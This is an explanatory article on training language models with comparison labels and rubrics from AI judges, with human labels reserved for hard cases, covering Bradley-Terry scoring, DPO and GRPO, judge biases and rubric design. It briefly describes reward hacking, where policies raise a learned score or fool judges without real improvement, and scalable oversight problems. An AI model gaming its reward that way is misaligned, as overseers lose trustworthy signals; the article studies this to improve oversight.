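# Training AI models on comparisons and rubrics made by AI judges, with human labels kept for the hardest cases

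## Why human judgment runs short, and the training loop built around that

Preference training is a standard way to shape a language model's behaviour on tasks that have no answer key. Developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the judgments, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another AI model makes them. Some developers combine the two by having an AI judge label most of the answers and people label the cases that the judge is likely to get wrong. The labels then train the next model and often the next judge.

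### How a model learns from comparisons

The recipe took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on tasks that were hard to score with a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched two one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trained the agent to do whatever the network scored highly. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the backflip took about an hour of their time.

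Language models go through the same steps with text in place of video. Building on earlier work with text, OpenAI used these steps to teach general-purpose models to follow instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the stages in textbook form. The model in training (the policy) writes two or more answers to one prompt. A rater compares two of them side by side (a comparison pair) and records which is better (a preference label). Developers use many such labels to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that its answers earn higher numbers.

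The method relies on judging being easier than writing. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book that people and models can often pick the better of two answers long before they could produce it. However, the label only shows which answer was judged better, and both may be wrong.

To get from relative labels to a score for each answer, the reward model uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a strength, s, and derives from the strengths the chance that answer i beats answer j:

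P(i beats j) = sigmoid(s_i − s_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Suppose one answer has a strength of 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer the stronger answer about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 raises this to about 88%, and equal strengths give 50%. As in chess ratings, only the difference matters, so adding ten to both strengths doesn't change the prediction.

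Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded labels probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the formula's probability for the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the stronger answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the weaker one. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps every predicted probability at 95%, however wide the gap in scores.

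Developers can choose between algorithms for the last step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of a frozen copy of the starting model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

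A learned score only approximates what people want, so a policy can raise the score without producing anything people like better. Researchers call this reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Preference training therefore works best as a loop, with new labels for each new version of the policy, which keeps demand for labels high.

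### Cost, speed and competence

Human raters could label one-second video clips cheaply, but labels for a legal memo or a mathematical proof are scarce because they are expensive and slow to produce, and the rater may not be able to tell which answer is right.

Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at $1 to more than $10 as of 2026, against less than one cent for a label from a model such as GPT-4o. Specialists can cost more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) valued 3,069 judgments by practising attorneys at $48,500, or about $16 each. Stronger AI judges cost more, which narrows the gap. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen warns that evaluation by AI can cost more than generating the answers, but still considers AI judges much cheaper than people.

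The time per comparison has grown even more. The contractors of 2017 typically took three to five seconds. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, experts from the relevant occupation compared finished deliverables and took over an hour per comparison on average, at least 700 times as long. Collecting a full set of labels also takes weeks. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, as six weeks of weekly batches, with much of the early data unusable. Buyers must also book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead. The policy keeps changing in the meantime, and labels help most when they concern answers from the current family of models, so slow labels are less useful by the time they arrive.

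Spending more money and time on human labels does not help when the rater cannot tell which answer is right. For example, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released eleven AI-generated preprints, each on a central problem in mathematics, and that an AI checker called OSVerify found a mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes. Outside experts confirmed them, and the preprints' main conclusions survived revision.

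AI-written proofs are hard for people to judge partly because they look careful. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems and needed at least two specialist referees for each of the 39 solutions. Referees repeatedly found solutions that worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but justified the hardest step only with a phrase about "standard arguments". The referees also sometimes disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the same 39 solutions into a test set by dropping one error-ridden system and every solution on which referees disagreed, which left 16. If each system submitted at most one solution per problem, disagreement accounts for at least 13 of the 23 solutions removed.

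AI reviewers are still not reliable. In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro repaired a flawed proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then caught an error that broke the proof. Nobody could have known from the three clean reviews that a better checker was needed.

### Two meanings of scalable oversight

Researchers discuss these shortages as "scalable oversight", a term they use for two different problems: overseeing very many outputs and overseeing outputs that people cannot easily evaluate.

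*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the problem of having too many training examples for people to judge carefully. In its example, developers want to reward an office-cleaning robot according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours, but nobody has that much time for every training example. They rely instead on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper proposes combining a small number of time-consuming judgments with frequent use of an imperfect proxy, and learning when the proxy can be trusted.

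In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. To study this problem before such systems existed, they used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than a group of experts. The participants must extract correct answers from the model without expert help, and the experts check the result only at the end. In a simplified version with multiple-choice questions and an answer key in place of the experts, people who could question an unreliable chatbot scored about ten percentage points higher than the chatbot alone. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since renamed the problem "amplified oversight" because the older term can also mean covering a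 large number of inputs, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

How much a small amount of human labour can help depends on whether there are too many cases to label or the cases are too hard to judge. If there are simply too many, a careful person can still produce a gold label, one reliable enough to count as correct, for any single case. A random sample of gold labels then shows how often the AI judge errs. But when the cases are too hard, the gold label is itself in doubt, and more hours from the same raters may not settle it.

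AI judges are useful mainly because they can review more than people can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends them because they extend oversight to far more inputs. It argues that sparse expert oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but can miss rare failures. It also acknowledges that a cheap judge will be less accurate than expensive oversight and usually weaker than the model it oversees.

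Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect AI to produce more work than people can check long before the work becomes too difficult for them. They point to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, where AI writes at least 75% of new code. That order is plausible for software, but in mathematics both problems have appeared at once. Websites that collect open problems already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports that for many of these proofs, no expert has volunteered to check them, and some submitters say they are not qualified to do so.

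### From human raters to written principles

Until 2022, the labels for RLHF came from people. That year Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which people write a list of principles and a model applies them. Lambert describes two stages. In one, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle from the list, and rewrites it, repeating this several times. The final versions become examples for the model to imitate. In the other, a model receives a prompt, some principles and two answers marked A and B, and chooses the answer that is better and closer to the principles. Those choices replace the human preference labels, and the rest of the RLHF pipeline stays the same. The Constitutional AI paper introduced the term RLAIF for this substitution.

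In early versions, the winner was whichever letter, A or B, the model rated more likely to come next. Developers now more often use a reasoning judge, which writes out its thinking before it gives a verdict. With either method, people use their judgment to word the principles rather than to label each comparison, and a few pages of text can govern any number of comparisons.

In Lambert's account, models of the GPT-3.5 generation were too unreliable to supervise training data, and models became usable as judges with GPT-4. By 2026 AI feedback had become the default, Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of the same course, yet leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A rule of thumb from the field helps explain why: human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate,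 but the policy learns a bias that runs through every label.

Researchers are therefore interested in combining human and AI judgments. Lambert cites studies that got the best results by sending hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Jain and colleagues did the same for fact-checking. Their AI rater scored 87.7%, against 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters, and having people rate the cases where the AI was unsure improved the overall score further. Discarding the hard cases would be cheaper but wasteful because, as *RLTHF* (2025) notes, the examples that are hard to judge are often the ones that matter most for adapting a model to a specialised task.

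### The loop in six steps

Together, these pieces form a cycle, which practitioners call a flywheel when each round's judgments improve the policy or the judge used in the next round.

1. Generate: the policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. Judge: an AI judge compares the answers in pairs, or grades each one against a rubric, a written list of criteria.
3. Route: a rule decides, case by case, whether to accept the judge's label or ask a person.
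4. Aggregate: a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry turns the labels into one score per answer.
5. Train: an algorithm such as DPO or GRPO updates the policy, and the human labels join the training data for the next judge.
6. Audit: people label a random sample of the cases that the judge settled alone, and developers count the disagreements.

In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and the policy writes four answers. Answer A is an unqualified yes. Answer B warns that the combination can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys. Answer C gives the same warning and adds that the risk is greater for people who also take a diuretic. Answer D declines to answer and recommends seeing a doctor.

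Four answers make six pairs. The judge compares each pair ten times, five times in each order, because many models favour whichever answer comes first. Five of the pairs produce lopsided votes. The votes on the sixth, B against C, split six to four for B, so the routing rule sends that pair to a pharmacist, who prefers C because the extra warning is correct and useful.

Aggregation combines the pharmacist's label with the judge's votes on the other five pairs. The fitted strengths might be 1.4 for C, 1.0 for B, −0.4 for D and −2.0 for A. The Bradley-Terry formula gives C a 60% chance of beating B and a 97% chance of beating A. The four strengths average zero, so GRPO makes answers like C and B more likely and answers like D and A less likely. With DPO, the developers might instead train on C as the preferred answer and A as the rejected one. The pharmacist's label on B and C also goes into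 the next judge's training set and may teach that judge to give more weight to a relevant warning.

The audit has people label a random sample of the comparisons that the routing rule left to the judge. Suppose the sample includes B against D, where the judge favoured B nine to one, and a second pharmacist labels it without seeing that result. If the pharmacist disagrees, the developers have found an error that routing would have missed because the judge's answers were so consistent.

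## How pairs of answers are produced and judged by a model

How developers obtain the two answers in a pair affects how hard it is for the judge to compare them and how much the trained model can learn from a correct verdict.

### Where the pairs come from

The most direct method is to sample several answers from the policy. The labels then apply to text the policy currently writes, but the answers tend to be very similar. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) note in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* that this similarity makes the answers harder to rank. Answers from different models vary more. RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, draws its four answers per prompt from a pool of more than 40 models.

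Developers can also make the two answers differ on purpose. They can have a model revise an answer, as in Constitutional AI, and pair the revision with the original. Or they can have a model make a good answer worse, such as by deleting the kidney warning from answer B in the ibuprofen example. Labelling the pair then takes almost no work, because the developers know which answer they damaged. However, a revision is not always an improvement, and the reward model may learn to detect editing instead of quality. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built pairs of this kind for a test, using a model to pad the worse answer so that a judge that favours length would pick it.

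In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) fitted new prompts to existing answers. For each starting prompt, models drawn from a pool of seven wrote four answers in set styles that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a model then wrote a new prompt that only this answer suited. In a set about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. None of the four answers is simply bad, so a judge has to read the prompt closely to choose.

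When a reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry model, each label changes the predicted gap in score between two answers in proportion to one minus the probability that the reward model already gave to that outcome. If the predicted gap is 4, the higher-scored answer has a 98% predicted chance of winning. A label that confirms this changes the scores about 1/28 as much as a label on a pair with a predicted gap of zero. Very easy pairs therefore add little to training once the reward model ranks them correctly.

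Labels on near-ties change the scores more, but often in the wrong direction. When the true score gap is 0.2, the weaker answer wins 45% of the time, and it takes roughly 400 labels to distinguish that preference from an even split with 95% confidence.

A wrong label on an easy pair does the most damage because it contradicts a confident prediction. Brocai and Becker (2026) therefore argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that overall consistency is a poor guide to a judge's quality. They had six judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty, and student essays with human grades. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict when the two texts were swapped on 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in difficulty and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. Across both sets, a judge's stability on distant pairs correlated strongly with how well its final ranking matched the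 human one (0.90), but its stability on close pairs correlated only weakly (0.25). Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts on the school texts, yet its ranking was almost as good as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%.

That is more reassuring for ranking texts of very different quality than for training on several samples from one policy, where most pairs are likely to be close in quality.

### One judgment, step by step

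A typical prompt to the judge contains an instruction to be impartial, the user's question, and two answers labelled A and B, with no sign of who wrote them. Software puts the answers in random order. The judge may write out its reasoning before it replies with A, B or a tie.

Some procedures require the judge to analyse the task or the answers before giving a verdict. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes how, in Arena-Hard-Auto, a test built from difficult user questions, the judge first drafts its own answer and then picks one of five verdicts. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had judges analyse two summaries criterion by criterion before comparing them.

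The judge then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped, and a fixed rule merges the two verdicts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps two matching verdicts, counts a win and a tie as a win, and counts two opposite wins as a tie. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an answer 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and averages the scores from the two orders. A win and a tie then average 0.75, which preserves some of the judge's uncertainty.

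The ibuprofen example shows what the swap can reveal. B beat C by six votes to four. Suppose the votes broke down like this:

| Order | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|
| B first | 5 | 0 |
| C first | 1 | 4 |

Nine of the ten votes went to whichever answer came first. If the developers take the majority in each order and apply the rule from Chen and colleagues, the result is a tie. If they had always shown B first, B would have won by five votes to none. That result would have passed the routing rule, and B would have entered the training data as the clear winner over the answer the pharmacist preferred. B beat D by nine votes to one. If B won all five comparisons when it came first and four of five when it came second, the order changed only one vote, and B wins either way.

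Collecting more votes with the answers in the same order would not have exposed the problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1) but chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Repeated sampling removes random variation, and there is often little of it. When Jayarao and colleagues took three samples from a 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose by about one percentage point for three times the compute.

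### Comparing two answers or scoring one

A judge can also read one answer at a time and score it, say from 1 to 10. This takes much less computation for large groups of answers. Eight answers need eight scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training a policy with a pairwise judge took far more computing power than training with single scores, and that policies learned to fool both kinds of judge.

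Scoring answers one at a time is cruder than comparing them, because a judge may give 8 out of 10 to two answers that it could tell apart side by side. In *RMGAP*, Qwen2.5-7B picked the right answer from a pair 44% of the time when it scored each answer alone, and 58% when it ranked all four answers together. The first figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the test counts tied scores as errors.

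However, comparing answers does not make a weak model a good judge. Wang and colleagues asked 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters to find the best of four answers. The models succeeded 17% of the time with single scores, 20% with pairwise comparisons and 21% with a full ranking, all below the 25% expected from guessing. The same models reached 34.5% when, instead of judging, they guessed the prompt from each answer and a program scored the answer by how closely the guess matched the real prompt.

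Scoring each answer separately doesn't remove order effects either, because if the prompt contains a rubric, the judge can react to the order of its items. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the items changed which answer GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases, although it was the least biased judge tested.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning greatly improved the small judges that Jayarao and colleagues tested. Qwen 3 4B averaged 79% on the original RewardBench when it answered at once and 90% when it reasoned first, using less than twice the compute. Showing the model seven worked examples instead raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used eight times as much compute as the plain prompt. With reasoning, 91% of verdicts stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped, up from 83% without it.

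Accuracy rose most on reasoning questions, from 77% to 96%, and on hard chat questions, from 60% to 79%. On safety questions, a written rubric without reasoning did better than reasoning alone (95% against 88%), perhaps because safety labels follow a policy that a model cannot infer without being given it. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the hard chat questions even with reasoning.

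Stronger models may gain less from longer reasoning. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges that included GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified answers with 96.5% accuracy at their default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. Both settings gave about 64% on the ambiguous cases, where a better judge would have been most useful.

### Accuracy on hard test sets

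JudgeBench is a demanding test of pairwise judgment because its labels are based on which answer is correct, not which one people liked. Norman and colleagues tested models on 350 items, and accuracy ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6%, GPT-5.4 81.2% and GPT-4o 66.7%. The results are from spring 2026, and the researchers had switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so the best current judges may well do better.

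The judges' scores differ much less on tests based on human preferences. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, the same 21 judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs for which they picked a winner. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but close to the bottom on JudgeBench, so a judge can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other.

The MT-Bench figures of 79% to 85% also overstate how well the judges agree with people. The judges' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, which explains only part of it. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of nearly 0.8. The percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, and the judges probably did badly on those.

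Judging which answer fits a user's particular wishes is harder still. The best of the 24 models and scoring methods in *RMGAP* chose the right answer from two 70% of the time and from four 49% of the time. Choosing correctly from four requires getting three comparisons right. If errors were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would give only 34% on sets of four, so the errors must cluster on the same prompts. Models produced most of the labels and people inspected a random 20% of the items, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the test.

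### Rewording the prompt

Zhou and Li also wrote each user prompt in three ways and counted how often a model ranked the four answers identically each time. The most accurate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave identical rankings for 58% of the items. Qwen3-235B, prompted to write out a full ranking, was just as accurate but gave identical rankings for only 16%. The test is strict because four answers have 24 possible orders and any change in order counts as a failure. A judge that only chooses between two answers may be more consistent, but the main results do not include one.

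Developers can also reword the judge's instructions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, longer instructions hardly changed accuracy, which stayed between 96.0% and 96.8%, but the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81% with the basic prompt to 52% with the most detailed one. This matters in training because both the number of errors and their direction affect what the policy learns.

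Even an option that the judge rarely uses can change its verdicts. When Zarei and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-V3.1 to call a tie, it did so on one of 1,200 pairs of summaries, but the share of its verdicts that depended on the order of the summaries rose from 53% to 70%.

### Position bias

Newer judges are not clearly less biased than older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested judges in twelve ways, each changing something that should not affect the verdict. The median 2026 judge, from a group that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, from 2024.

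The order of the answers is the most studied of these influences. Researchers usually measure its effect as the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped. That share depends heavily on the judge and the material. *LLMAdBench* (2026), for example, measured it on answers containing advertisements.

| Source | Judges and material | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
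| Norman and colleagues | 16 judges, MT-Bench | 9% (median) |
| Norman and colleagues | the same judges, JudgeBench | 17% (median) |
| Zarei and colleagues | 4 judges, news summaries of similar length, no ties allowed | 24% to 53% |
| *LLMAdBench* | 8 judges, answers with advertisements | 31% (mean) |
| Awuni and colleagues | 4 older open-weight judges, chat questions | 55% (all judges together) |

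A judge that chose at random would contradict itself half the time when the two answers were swapped, so a contradiction rate above 50% shows that their order is influencing its verdicts.

Which position a judge favours can depend on the prompt and the material. In the tests by Brocai and Becker, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent verdicts favoured the first text when it compared school texts and the second when it compared student essays. Zarei and colleagues found that judges usually favoured the summary printed next to the source article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom often reversed the bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little position bias on MT-Bench, but on a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of its verdicts changed with the order, and in 794 of those cases it chose whichever summary came second. Developers therefore have to measure the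 bias with their own prompt and material.

Averaging the judge's results over both orders cancels a steady preference for one position, but it also understates how strongly the judge prefers one answer over the other. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 1 in log-odds, so that an unbiased judge picks the stronger one 73% of the time. If the judge also gives a bonus of 3 to whichever answer comes first, it picks the stronger answer 98% of the time when that answer comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which still favors the stronger answer but is much closer to a tie than 73%.

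It is therefore better to make the judge less sensitive to order in the first place. Zarei and colleagues asked judges to assess each criterion separately, write an analysis first and call a tie where they saw no difference. Adding the analysis and the tie option to separate assessment cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. However, more than half of the comparisons ended as ties in both orders, and only 9% to 29% produced a consistent winner. No people labelled the summaries, so it is unclear how many of the ties were real. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another approach, in which the judge is trained with a reward for giving the same verdict in both orders.

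### Length and style

Swapping the order of the answers cannot correct a preference for longer ones, because it doesn't change their length. In the first drafts that Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. They then held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, using a program that counted the words and sent drafts back for revision, and the share fell to 57%. Length bias may not explain the whole drop, since a longer summary can also win by containing more of the facts.

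Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench, but they caution against extending that result to other tasks. Jayarao and colleagues measured the effect of length more cleanly by padding bad answers with words that didn't improve them. The padding changed about 26% of the small judge's verdicts when it answered immediately and 17% when it reasoned first. Developers can limit the length of answers in advance or correct for it statistically, as the AlpacaEval leaderboard does.

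Formatting has a similar effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain answers with versions that used headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges chose it almost every time. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate. With only 30 pairs, the human figure is rough, but the gap between it and the other four judges is too large for readability alone to explain.

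Some preferences are about wording. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering or fuller of jargon, and compared how people and models reacted. Reward models differed most from people on vagueness and jargon, while AI judges differed most on length and vagueness. The usual remedy for formatting is to strip it from both answers before the judge sees them, or to correct for it statistically, as with length. Neither method works for vagueness, because it is part of what the answer says.

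### Preference for a judge's own or similar models

Model judges often choose their own answers. This may be bias, but a strong model's answers are also often better. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues used mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answer was right. On mathematics problems where either Qwen2.5-72B or the model it was compared with was right, but not both, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own solution. But when its own solution was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

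The second figure is weaker evidence of self-preference than it looks, because a model that gets a problem wrong is probably also a poor judge of other models' solutions to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, it is judging poorly rather than favoring its own answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduces harmful self-preference, but the corrected measure gave mixed results and sometimes showed an increase in Qwen models.

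A preference for related models is better established. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four, and no judge saw its own output. To separate this preference from answer quality, they compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62% of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54% from the other three. The average advantage across families was 6.7 percentage points, and it persisted when they controlled for human verdicts on the same pairs. Familiar wording seems to explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and the estimated effect shrank by 61% when they controlled for this. The size of the preference varies by model, and *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality deserved.

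A judge from a different model family than the policy is the obvious remedy for a judge's preference for answers from its own family. That preference distorts the labels when a pair compares the policy's answer with one from another model or a person. If both answers are samples from the same policy, the preference applies equally to both and largely cancels out.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges from different model families can dilute each judge's preference for models from its own family. The panel's make-up still matters, because in the study by Awuni and colleagues, other line-ups of the same judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel that gave every family equal weight. Judges also disagree often enough on single pairs for averaging to help. The four judges in the news-summary test had kappas of only 0.29 to 0.52 with one another, although they ranked the summarising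 models in broadly the same order.

Averaging cannot remove biases or mistakes that the judges share. If four of five judges nearly always choose the formatted answer, a majority vote will too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one judge was confident and wrong, and the median verdict of three other models was wrong in the same way every time.

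## How models write rubrics and grade against them

Developers can give an AI judge a rubric instead of a general instruction to pick the better answer. The judge then decides many small questions, such as whether an answer mentions kidney strain, and a formula turns those decisions into a score.

### The rubric score

Formally, a rubric is a list of criteria c_1 to c_k with weights w_1 to w_k. For a prompt x and an answer y, c_j(x, y) is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. A positive weight rewards something the answer should contain, and a negative weight penalises a fault. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, divide the points an answer earns by the most it could earn:

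score(x, y) = Σ_j w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ_{j: w_j > 0} w_j

An invented rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this, with a 1 wherever an answer meets the criterion:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the combination can raise blood pressure | +5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warns about kidney strain | +5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Says a diuretic increases the risk | +3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
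| Recommends asking a doctor | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Calls the combination safe without qualification | −5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The positive weights add up to 15. Answer C earns 13 points and scores 13/15, or 0.87. Answer A earns nothing and loses five points, so its score is below zero.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides each answer's points by the sum of all the weights. With a weight of −5, that sum would be 10 and answer C would score 1.3. The paper avoids this by wording faults positively in training, so the last criterion becomes "avoids calling the combination safe without qualification", with a weight of +5. The four scores are then 0, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.35. The ranking stays the same because every answer gains five points and is divided by the same new sum. The usual form of GRPO subtracts the group's average score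 and divides by the standard deviation, so both versions train the policy identically. The choice matters when developers average or compare scores across prompts.

The judge can check each criterion separately, with software adding up the results, or it can read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10. Separate checks show exactly where an answer lost points, but they take more compute. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and had 7.5 criteria per rubric on average, so grading each criterion separately takes about 120 checks per prompt instead of 16. In their experiments, the single score trained the better policy overall, and they describe fixed weights for combining separate checks as potentially brittle and hard to tune.

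### Writing a rubric from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues produced rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions by having a model read each question with a reference answer and write criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150. An answer earns five points for using the right formula, five for recommending about 150 and four for explaining why a partial correction is safer.

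A rubric written this way can repeat errors in the question. Another question asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence: boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric still gives four points for explaining what immulcifiers do, so an answer that questioned the word could score lower than one that accepted it.

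Gunjal and colleagues used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than training on a plain score from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%.

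Another experiment, which used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
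| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge the reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the last, and turning that answer into a rubric accounts for the other 4.2. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so part of the gain there may come from answers that suit this judge. The GPQA gain is smaller but is more reliable evidence because GPQA is graded against an answer key.

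Writing a rubric for each prompt mattered more than the rubric's details. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the answer is concise, did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Leaving out the pitfalls did not change the score, and leaving out the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls had little effect because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

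### Adding criteria during training

A model can find those mistakes by reading what the policy writes. Rezaei and colleagues start from an existing rubric and add criteria at every training step. They pair an answer from the current policy with one from a control model, which is either the starting model or the policy before its latest update. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. A second pass merges duplicates. Eight pairs per prompt yield about eight new criteria. Many reward evidence or practicality, and some discourage padding or other ways of gaming the score.

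AlpacaEval uses a judge to compare a policy's answers with those of a reference model. The method raised the policy's win rate on this benchmark from 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone to 55.0%. When o3-mini read single answers instead of pairs, the win rate was 48.1%. Comparing two answers apparently makes it easier to see what a rubric lacks.

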